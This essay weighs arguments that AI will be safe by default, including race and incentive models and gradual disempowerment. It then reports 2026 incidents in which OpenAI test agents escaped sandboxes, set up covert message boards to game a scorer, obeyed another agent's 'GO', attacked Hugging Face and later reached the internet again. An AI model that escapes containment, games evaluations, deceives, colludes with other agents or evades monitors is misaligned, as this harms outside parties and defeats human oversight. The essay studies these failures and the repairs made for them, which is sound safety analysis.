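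He was less sure of his other reasons. One was that AI systems should become easier to understand as they improve, at least for a while. A program that only sorts photographs can rely on odd patterns that people never use, and Shah joked about networks with a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A system that has to work in the wider world will need concepts such as cause, desire and deception, because they are useful for almost everything. Researchers can already search for the image that most strongly activates a single artificial neuron, and Shah imagined them finding a neuron that responds when one person in a dialogue is deceiving another.

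Finding such a neuron would not prove that the system is deceptive, because an honest system needs the concept of deception too. Shah also did not think AI would always use human concepts. He wanted to get safely to systems about ten times as intelligent as people, and then have those systems help with their successors.

Finally, Shah doubted the pessimists' view of AI. Many of their arguments treat an AI as two separate parts, an objective and a general intelligence that will pursue any objective. On this picture, an AI with the wrong objective will seek power and resources, since these help with almost any goal. Shah thought training produces something messier, a bundle of rules of thumb that tended to earn reward. Humans are similarly messy, in that they pursue money and power to some extent but also change their minds about what they want. Shah said this mostly lowered his confidence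 in the arguments for danger and was not an argument for safety. When an interviewer objected that a human with enough power could also be dangerous, he agreed.

### What the optimists had in common

The four researchers in the newsletter found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing. They expected the problem to become easier once people had powerful systems to study, and they trusted AI researchers to respond to the evidence. The argument depends on this trust, because the early failures that gradual progress produces help only if somebody acts on them.

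Bergal was struck by how little of the reasoning was technical. Whether people fix a faulty system or hack around the fault and release it again depends on how they behave inside companies, and she suggested that economists or sociologists might be better able to judge this. Christiano said he knew little about the relevant institutions, and both he and Shah said they could change their minds after learning how institutions had handled comparable problems. The most important premise is about institutions, so the interviewees' knowledge of machine learning supports their conclusion less than one might suppose.

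These researchers did not claim to have refuted the pessimists either. Shah and Gleave said they understood other people's views less well than they wanted to, and Christiano said very few people in machine learning knew where MIRI's intuitions came from. Hanson complained that he had published criticisms for years and received very little engagement.

### What Shah's 90% refers to

Shah's 90% estimate has circulated in several versions. Bergal originally asked him how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, but immediately objected that this sounded far too confident for a prediction about the future.

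Later in the interview, Shah explained that he had imagined the AI safety field vanishing but its past work remaining, along with AI researchers who came to the subject without any influence from effective altruism or the rationalist community, a related movement that grew up around online writing about clear thinking. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, then reported a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. The summary above the transcript makes a much narrower claim, that AI will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", that is, by working against them in pursuit of other goals, and the newsletter gives yet another version.

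| Version | What has a 90% chance | What the imagined world lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | Things go well | Additional safety research by "us" |
| Shah's explanation | "We're still fine" | The AI safety field, except its past work and independent researchers |
| Bergal's 2019 post | AI systems are safe | Additional intervention |
| Summary of the transcript | AI does not cause human extinction by working against people | Additional work by current longtermists |
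| Newsletter | AI does not cause an existential catastrophe | Additional work by longtermists |

These are different claims. If a dictator uses obedient AI to rule forever, things have not gone well and an existential catastrophe has occurred, but the version about extinction is still true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that hostile AI kills everyone and a 6% chance of some other AI catastrophe. Then the version about extinction has a 90% chance of being true, while the newsletter's version has an 84% chance. Anyone who gives both 90% assigns no probability to dictators, lock-in or a hostile AI that takes over and keeps people alive.

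The right-hand column matters as much because "without additional intervention", read literally, would also exclude repairs by the companies' own engineers. Those repairs are the main reason Shah is optimistic.

According to a note added to the transcript at his request, Shah was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. He has since called the version of the estimate about extinction the best one. His 90% is therefore an estimate about narrow AI risk, and strictly only about the part that ends in extinction. It also doesn't take other researchers' opinions into account. He has said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

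The 90% also combines two very different situations. Shah gave a 70% chance of doom, "maybe more", if the best AI goes from below human level to vastly above it within about a week. Nobody would have time to correct such a system, and it would hardly matter whether its concepts had once resembled ours. If the chance of such a jump is 10%, it contributes seven of the ten percentage points of risk. The other three come from the 90% chance of gradual progress, which puts the risk in that case at only about 3%. Most of the risk in Shah's estimate would then come from a scenario that he found unlikely and said he couldn't really picture.

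### Christiano's expected-value argument

Christiano estimates that AI risk removes about 10% of the future's expected value. He bases this partly on the argument that few threats can be that large, since a hundred of them would leave almost nothing. A commenter, TurnTrout, asked why we should assume that the future is worth much. He thought there were good reasons to believe this, but did not find any in Christiano's argument. The reply was that robust worlds, which face few such threats, contain about 10,000 times as much value as fragile ones, so we should plan mainly for robust worlds unless we are quite confident that ours is fragile.

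Weighting worlds by their value makes the 10% hard to interpret, because a large chance of catastrophe can mean only a small loss of expected value. Suppose our world is equally likely to be robust or fragile. A fragile world is worth little even if AI does no harm, since other dangers will probably ruin it. An AI catastrophe would destroy all the value of either kind of world, so little is lost if the world is fragile.

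| | Robust world | Fragile world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is ours | 50% | 50% |
| Expected value if AI does no harm | 100 | 1 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 90% |
| Expected value after allowing for AI | 90 | 0.1 |

The expected value of the future would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5 without AI risk, and is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45.05 with it. AI risk therefore reduces the expected value by about 11%, close to Christiano's figure. But the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. Christiano did not say he believed anything like this, but his 10% estimate is consistent with it.

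Another commenter, Ofer, noticed that the same reasoning could support the opposite conclusion. If things go well in a robust world whatever people do, effort there achieves nothing, and all of it should go to the fragile worlds. He suggested that the worlds that matter most for our decisions may be those with a single major danger that people can reduce by taking it seriously. This is close to how Christiano saw AI. Even his optimistic estimate was that ordinary development would lose 10% of the future's value, and he thought longtermists could cut that loss to 5%.

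### Shah's view in 2026

Shah later joined Google DeepMind, where he leads the work on AGI safety and alignment. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) reports his view that nobody had a very compelling argument that AI would be either dangerous or safe by default. He favoured a worldwide slowdown if someone could enforce it. He also warned that solving the technical problem might not be enough, because the company with the most powerful system might choose the wrong safety technique, and the risks of misuse, war between great powers, authoritarianism and lock-in would remain.

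Shah was still optimistic about narrow AI risk when Robert Wiblin interviewed him again for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 (released in 2026). He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but he knows of no argument that we should expect it. For example, some researchers worry that training will teach AI systems to deceive. Companies currently train them with rewards on tasks that last a week at most, so Shah says the natural prediction is a system that grabs whatever reward it can get in that time, not one with a long-term plan to take power.

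He also still expects gradual progress. He worked with Epoch AI, a research institute, to combine scores from many tests into one measure of AI ability, which rose steadily from 2020 onwards. He thinks AI will probably speed up its own development dramatically at some point, but over years rather than months, because the first automated researchers will be expensive and inefficient.

Shah's account of AI companies has become less reassuring. In 2019 he said that developers would fix problems because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He now stresses how hard it is to change anything in a product such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, which has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once. A change that makes the model safer can interfere with other requirements in ways nobody foresaw, so the company can do only a few things for safety at a time. Shah advises outsiders to think of AI companies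 as apathetic rather than hostile, which would mean that a problem could go unfixed without anyone deciding to ignore it.

One researcher worries more about governance than about technical research. AI that speeds up capabilities research should also speed up safety research, because the two kinds of work are so similar. But governments might lack AI suited to their own work, or be unwilling to use it.

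Shah also counts on being able to monitor how AI systems reason. Many write out a chain of thought before answering, and he estimated that monitoring this text would stay useful for another four or five years. In September 2026, he and a colleague, Anca Dragan, described a worrying fall in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting, they thought that competition might weaken companies' incentive to be transparent and that regulation could help. They still believed that companies could keep building stronger models if they designed them to be transparent. Regulators are part of ordinary development too, but in 2019 Shah had expected AI researchers to do most of the work of handling the risk.

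### Slow adoption and resilient institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach an optimistic conclusion for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate stages, and the later ones are slow. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they reorganised their factories around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because buyers and regulators want evidence first.

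Narayanan and Kapoor also apply this argument to narrow AI risk. An AI has to prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones, and a system that carried instructions to disastrous extremes would fail early. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

These researchers don't expect alignment to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rather strengthen defences on the recipient's side. More generally, they favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to absorb harm and recover when prevention fails.

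Shah's optimism depends on gradual progress in what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's depends more on gradual progress in what people let it do, so it could survive a sudden advance in a laboratory, but it is more vulnerable to AI systems that obtain access nobody has given them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation, as Wiblin recounts in his introduction to a series of lectures by Christiano (Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This did not require a bank, a hospital or any other outside organization to adopt the agents first. AI companies can also adopt their own systems for research much faster than the rest of the economy does.

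### Christiano's change of view

Of the five, Christiano has changed his view most clearly. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Infobae, that month he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called both figures personal judgements.

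In November he told a Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world. He put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as possible. He expected them to go more slowly and the chance to be much lower, but still exceptionally high even with realistic government responses. He now thinks the world should probably slow AI development.

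These figures can't be compared directly with his 10% from 2019, which was not a probability, but his reasons show the change more clearly. In 2019 he thought developers had a good chance of getting AI to do what they wanted. By 2026 he believed their training methods were producing models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes only taught the models to cheat more cleverly.

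Christiano said in 2019 that a treacherous turn by a system too weak to cause a catastrophe might change his mind. He now argues that the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Shah had also expected failures on this scale to come first, and found that reassuring because people would learn from them. Christiano thinks developers cannot yet count on any of the available fixes to work.

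## Which risks might ordinary incentives leave unsolved?

Rohin Shah is confident that developers would see AI systems fail in small ways and then fix the cause. Several readers of his newsletter objected in the comments. Shah answered most of them, but his answers are most convincing when the danger is extinction.

### Patching the symptom

One commenter, FactorialCode, thought machine-learning researchers tended to try fixes until something seemed to work. The example was the generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of image generator then in wide use. GANs made very convincing pictures but left out whole classes of image. One trained on photographs of pets might draw excellent cats and dogs but no rabbits. Researchers were slow to notice the gap because they had largely stopped using the older measure that would have exposed it. FactorialCode considered their later remedies hacks that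 never fully solved the problem.

Shah replied that researchers do this when the results don't immediately matter. Missing rabbits matter little to someone who just wants a few attractive pictures, and someone who needs rabbits can use another kind of model. He wanted to see a case where a random fix had done real harm.

FactorialCode cited the 2018 Uber crash. In FactorialCode's account, the car's software could not reliably tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one, and the engineers worked around the problem instead of fixing it. Shah guessed that the engineers or their managers had known about the risk and thought it worth taking, and he agreed that this was evidence against his position. If he was right, a clearer warning would not have helped, because the people in charge already knew about the risk.

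Shah still defended hacks in general, since they work well for the vast majority of problems. He would count a hack as evidence against his view only if withdrawing the system would have been the better decision. That test is fair but hard to apply in time. Suppose a model lies about its work and its developer penalises every lie that reviewers catch. Reviewers would then catch fewer lies whether the model had become honest or better at lying.

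Bergal thought it would help to study cases where technology workers corrected faulty software even though this hurt short-term profits. A patch is usually cheaper than a redesign, so a company that fixes a fault its customers complain about has not shown that it would fix one they can't see. In his interview with her group, Gleave said he thought self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that the danger of a car hitting somebody is very obvious.

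### A warning that comes too late

FactorialCode also doubted that a sufficiently frightening failure would come before an irreversible one. FactorialCode claimed that AI researchers would change how they work only after a disaster at least as large as Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident that cost something like $100 billion and scared the public and the industry into taking safety seriously. But an AI system able to cause a disaster on that scale might be only slightly weaker than one nobody could control, so developers could build the uncontrollable system before the disaster happened.

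Shah thought a smaller warning could be enough. He imagined a care-home robot that pretends its patients are fine to preserve its own existence, until one dies and someone discovers why. FactorialCode replied with a similar real case that Shah had not heard of, in which an algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care optimized a badly chosen objective and harmed a great many people.

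After considering a real example, Shah revised his view of what would persuade researchers. They would have to believe that artificial general intelligence was near and see an AI deliberately cause a problem, knowing that its makers did not want it. This makes his position more precise but also more fragile, because a system must be fairly capable before it can understand what its makers want and deliberately act against it. The warnings that would persuade researchers will therefore come later than the crude failures he first described.

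Gradual progress can still leave little time to respond. Suppose AI systems first cause an alarming failure when they can work unaided for a week, and first become impossible to stop when they can work unaided for sixteen weeks. That is four doublings, so people would have four years to respond if the length of task doubles every year, but only sixteen months if it doubles every four months. Sixteen months is not long to agree on a law, let alone a treaty. When a commenter pointed out that continuous progress need not be slow, Shah said he would still be somewhat optimistic about coordination. He accepted that such situations could plausibly end in doom, and said this was why his estimate was 90% and not 95% or 99%.

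Another reader, Donald Hobson, worried that even if most researchers heeded a warning, the few who ignored it could still cause harm. Laws differ between countries, and AI research mainly requires access to a computer. Shah expected that human-level AI would eventually run on a laptop, but that earlier versions would need far more computing power. If so, only a few organisations would have to agree at first, though the agreement would become harder to maintain as the cost fell.

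### The comparison with energy companies

Wei Dai's objection was about motives. He wrote that much of the energy industry ignores warnings about the future harm from some forms of energy production and even tries to obscure them. AI companies will probably make huge profits in the years before artificial general intelligence, and many people will benefit from their products. The disasters that have happened by then may look tolerable next to those benefits. Experts will probably also disagree about how serious the future risks are, so anyone who wants to continue will be able to quote an expert in support.

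Shah saw a major difference between the energy and AI industries. The worst effects of climate change do little harm to the people who run energy companies, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. He also suggested that there may not have been clear warnings of climate change.

Shah's reply has two limits. First, as he acknowledged, it requires executives to believe that running a program might kill everyone, not merely repeat the last embarrassing accident, and to agree roughly on how likely this is. He thought this was achievable because most machine-learning researchers already agreed that building such a system without some argument for its safety would be very risky. Second, as Dai argued, some existential catastrophes leave the people who caused them alive and comfortable.

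### Racing

Even executives who understand the danger might accept it to get ahead of a competitor. Shah was less worried about this than most of his colleagues. He argued that racing a little faster gives a developer slightly more control over the future but also slightly raises the chance that everybody dies. Because that loss would be enormous compared with the small gain, he thought caution was best for every developer. He called this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

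Shah said he would worry more if the risk were real but some developers didn't believe in it when powerful systems arrived. He would also worry more if the prize were larger because a little more speed made a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else) much more likely. During the exchange with Dai, he added that he had become less optimistic about races over the previous week, mostly after talking to governance researchers in Oxford, though he did not know how far to change his mind.

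*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a simple model of such a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

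A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the equilibrium, suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

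1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Each extra win replaces a rival's AI with its own. This is worth *e* if the AI succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is worth *s* × *e* on average. The gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The loss is ε/*n*.
4. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

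The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ is at least *en*. With µ set to 1, the formula gives these results:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

A higher µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more to the result than cutting corners does. Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If each also knows the other's, the chance is about 42%, because the leader will cut corners whenever it sees a rival close behind.

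The model's results fit Shah's view when the prize is small. Teams choose complete safety if they care little about who wins or can gain little by skimping. But two bitter rivals still accept a 50% chance of disaster, even though a disaster in the model is equally bad for every team. So the prospect of dying in a catastrophe isn't enough to make decision-makers careful unless they also find a competitor's success tolerable. Shah recognised this, saying that much depends on whether developers think they share values or are in a zero-sum contest. He believed that machine-learning researchers saw themselves as mostly sharing values, and he wanted more longtermists to spread that understanding. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend building trust, merging projects and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward.

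The model's percentages are not forecasts. It has a single winner and a single moment of danger, so it is of little use for understanding a world where several companies release a slightly better system every few months. The model also has no government regulator, and one reader asked about adding one in a discussion titled *AI Arms Race*. Another point in the discussion was that developers may need some safety just to make an AI effective in the real world. If unsafe systems don't work well enough to win, developers have much less reason to skimp on safety.

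### Private and social losses

A developer can also take too much risk even without competitors, because it would bear only part of the harm. For example, a company might stand to gain 10 units by releasing a model early. If the release caused a catastrophe, the company would lose 1,000 units and society as a whole would lose 1,000,000.

The company expects to gain as long as the added risk of catastrophe is below 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. If the company's 10 units are the only benefit, society expects to gain only when the risk is below 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.001%. At an added risk of 0.5%, the company expects to gain 10 − 5 = 5 units, while society expects to lose 5,000 and gain 10. People at the company can mean no harm, estimate the risk correctly, care about their own survival and still accept a thousand times more risk than society should.

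The gap between the two limits depends on how much the developer itself would lose. In the table below, society always loses 1,000,000 units, so its limit stays at 0.001%.

| Catastrophe | Developer's own loss | Highest added risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1,000 | 1% |
| Extinction, if the developer values survival 100 times more | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Misuse by a customer, followed by fines and lost sales | 50 | 20% |
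| Lock-in that favours the developer | 0 | Any |

Shah's reply about energy companies in effect places AI developers in the top two rows of the table. A company that puts a very high value on its owners' lives will behave far more cautiously than one that fears only a fine. But even the most cautious company in the table accepts a risk ten times society's limit.

The bottom row differs from the others because the people taking the risk may lose nothing if a company, or the government it works for, ends up permanently in charge. They may even want that outcome, in which case warnings that the technology could entrench its owners would encourage them. Alignment doesn't remove this danger, because a ruler who relies on AI needs it to obey.

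False beliefs also widen the gap. A company that underestimates the danger by a factor of ten will accept a 10% risk believing it to be 1%. This is how disagreement about the risk, the first of Shah's two worries, causes harm. The total risk also grows with the number of companies. If ten companies each make one release that adds an independent 0.5% risk, the combined risk is 4.9%, even though each company stayed well within its own limit.

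Governments can narrow the gap by raising the private loss, for example by fining companies for dangerous near misses. Such fines are part of ordinary development too, so the example doesn't prove that ordinary development must fail. It does suggest that government help is most needed for risks that the threat of damages can't deter. That threat works for fraud and faulty cars, but no court would exist to award damages after extinction, and people who seized power would appoint the judges.

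### Gradual disempowerment

In the examples so far, someone makes a decision that could cause a catastrophe. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that may not require such a decision. It argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, until they can no longer regain it.

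The argument relies on institutions having so far needed human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it has much less reason to make sure they are represented.

In one country, this might begin when a freight company replaces its dispatchers with AI because its competitors have done so and charge less. Pension funds invest in the companies with the best returns, which employ the fewest people. As wages shrink, the finance ministry comes to depend on a handful of AI firms for tax revenue. Ministers start following AI systems' advice because it is better than their officials'. Audiences prefer news and films made by AI, some of which persuasively present human control as old-fashioned and wasteful. By the time people object, striking or refusing to pay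 taxes would have almost no effect, because AI does the work and AI firms provide most of the revenue.

Everyone in this story had a decent reason for what they did. If the freight company had kept its dispatchers, it would have gone bankrupt without saving the country. As in the earlier example, each choice brings a clear private gain and adds almost nothing to the total risk. Kulveit et al. also expect the changes to reinforce one another. Economic power shapes what people believe and how governments decide, and changes in culture affect what people buy and vote for. They consider the result an existential catastrophe because the loss of influence would be effectively irreversible.

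*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the idea as a useful way of looking at misalignment and the concentration of power, but not as an important risk of its own. It argues that no known version of the story meets three conditions together: it does not depend crucially on misaligned AI, it disempowers all humans instead of leaving a few in charge, and it is about as plausible as a power-seeking AI or a coup carried out with AI. The freight story is open to this objection because, unless the AI systems stop obeying them, the owners of the AI firms seem to have gained the influence that everyone else lost.

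The response takes one version more seriously, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, though it says only "maybe this is plausible". Most of humanity would still lack influence in the power-concentration case, so the criticism does more to change the explanation of the danger than to remove it.

Another criticism is that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A coup or an AI takeover may be unstoppable once it becomes visible, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people facing a slow process would have time to understand it and powerful AI to help them respond. If literally everyone were losing out, everyone would also have a very strong incentive to stop it.

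This repeats Shah's argument about small failures and has the same weakness. It assumes that people can still act once they understand the problem, but here they are losing the ability to act. People who share an incentive also may not act together. A discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes this point about AI systems that faithfully represent individual people. Even if everyone had one, these systems would not necessarily solve important collective problems in humanity's favour. For example, a freight company's perfectly loyal AI adviser would still tell it that it had to cut costs.

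Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much alignment would solve. Critics expect people with trustworthy AI to foresee the danger and reform their institutions. Kulveit et al. doubt that giving each person good advice would lead to good collective decisions. Nobody has tested this, since no society has yet had AI representatives of that quality.

### Wei Dai's inference

If ordinary incentives deal with some risks better than others, people who want to reduce AI risk have a reason to work on the risks they deal with less well. Dai drew this conclusion from Shah's view of warning signs. Dai argued that if warning signs will lead people to meet a minimum standard anyway, that of an AI that does not work against us, longtermists should work on the problems beyond that standard, and Shah agreed.

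Dai later listed some of those problems in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that AI systems may coordinate so well that ever larger organisations become more efficient, which would concentrate wealth and power. Another is that AI may be bad at philosophy and lead a society that relies on it into permanent moral mistakes. He also included the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good.

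The inference holds only if the warning signs arrive in time and developers respond by stopping until they have removed the cause. The objections about patches, late warnings and racing all count against these assumptions. The inference also assumes that people would reach the minimum standard anyway, without longtermists' help. If they will reach it only because longtermists already work on it, some longtermists must keep working on it.

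Dai's conclusion also depends on a less obvious assumption, that the neglected problems beyond narrow AI risk are tractable. Suppose a hundred more researchers could cut narrow AI risk from 10% to 9%, but the neglected problems are so hard that the same researchers could cut their risk only from 20% to 19.9%. The researchers would then do ten times as much good by working on narrow AI risk, even though it is the smaller risk.

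They must also be urgent. A commenter on one of Dai's later posts suggested leaving most of the philosophical problems until after artificial general intelligence exists, provided that people can still correct it. The commenter acknowledged that the public might use this power to replace right answers with wrong ones. The suggestion also would not help with lock-in or a race, which could settle matters before anyone could make corrections.

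In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and he assumes they are unlikely to release an AI while such a problem remains visibly unsolved. Solving a legible problem would then remove an obstacle to release, leaving less time to work on the problems they don't understand. He therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems may do no good, or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. In 2020 he had made the weaker argument that longtermists could do more good elsewhere.

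He acknowledged a counterargument, which he attributed to Christiano, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve an obscure one. For example, researchers might learn skills they will need for much stronger systems by making today's models follow instructions.

Several commenters rejected the assumption that leaders would wait. One pointed out that unsolved alignment problems were already visible and that nobody powerful was trying to halt development. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do delay a release. But if narrow AI risk isn't one of them, his argument gives longtermists no reason to stop working on it.

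## Have developers and governments fixed problems as they appeared?

Shah and Christiano both said in 2019 that learning how institutions had handled comparable safety problems could change their minds. AI companies' own record since then provides some evidence. For each problem, it matters whether anyone noticed it before it did serious harm, whether the developer fixed the cause or only the symptom, what the repair required, and who made the developer act.

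In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. This was an easy case because users could see the fault and the company could restore the earlier version. The incidents of 2026 are a harder test because they began inside research systems, where no customers could report them.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Each agent's task was to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do at their best. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents.

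Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate anyway, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

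OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. According to the technical report it published in August, a training run on May 8 accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to break out of its sandbox to get them. Four days later, another agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the server and left notes, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team saw part of this around that time.

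On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the security test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents' activity knocked out the server on July 4. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day agents built a new message board using a different method, and by July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

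OpenAI's July repair closed particular routes but left the agents' habit of looking for such routes, which is the kind of patching that worried FactorialCode. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an earlier training run had reinforced such probing, which may have made the model behind most of the attack more inclined to do it.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not knowingly accept the danger, because they didn't know about the message board that other staff had identified a week earlier. This fits Shah's later description of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. It also shows a weakness in the argument from small failures, which works only if someone with the authority and the will to stop the work learns of the failure.

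Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and that it linked the activity to the breach the next day and told Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

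OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented all this. In later tests, its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by August, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim benefits from hindsight, since the company had improved its monitors after studying the incident. But before July it was already monitoring much of its other work and had left these tests out. The tests were designed to run with safeguards turned off, but OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning without affecting what they could do.

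So OpenAI protected its customers better than it protected outsiders from its research. This is roughly what we would expect if companies make AI safe mainly because of commercial pressure. Customers will complain or leave if an agent deletes their files, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI responded much more forcefully after the attack. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI also tightened its sandboxes and extended the monitoring. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity.

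OpenAI took these measures even though they were expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation had probably used another $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. OpenAI has also mentioned large engineering costs and delays to its research, without giving a total.

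Some of the repairs addressed the causes of the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. In July, one agent had held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it because another agent posted "GO". OpenAI now also trains models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

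To check whether the training had worked, OpenAI built a version of the test that deliberately gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took this opportunity in 56% of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that the newer Astra never did. This is the best evidence that the training fixed the cause of the problem. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and it acknowledges that future incidents may look different. A model that had only learned to recognise such bait would also get a perfect score.

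The outside investigation can't settle the matter because its assignment included neither the warnings in May nor the planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between July 7 and July 13. They took no payment, and although OpenAI could redact non-public information, they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Public information about the missed warnings and the quality of the repairs still comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

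### The September escape and later disclosures

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. About three weeks later it stopped training its most capable models again, because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

OpenAI says it contained the problem this time. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to the company, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training on October 1. It added that it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding their actions from its monitors.

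This was a better response than the one in early July, when OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and carried on. This time it looked for others before restarting. Still, the agents found their new ways out after more than a month of security work.

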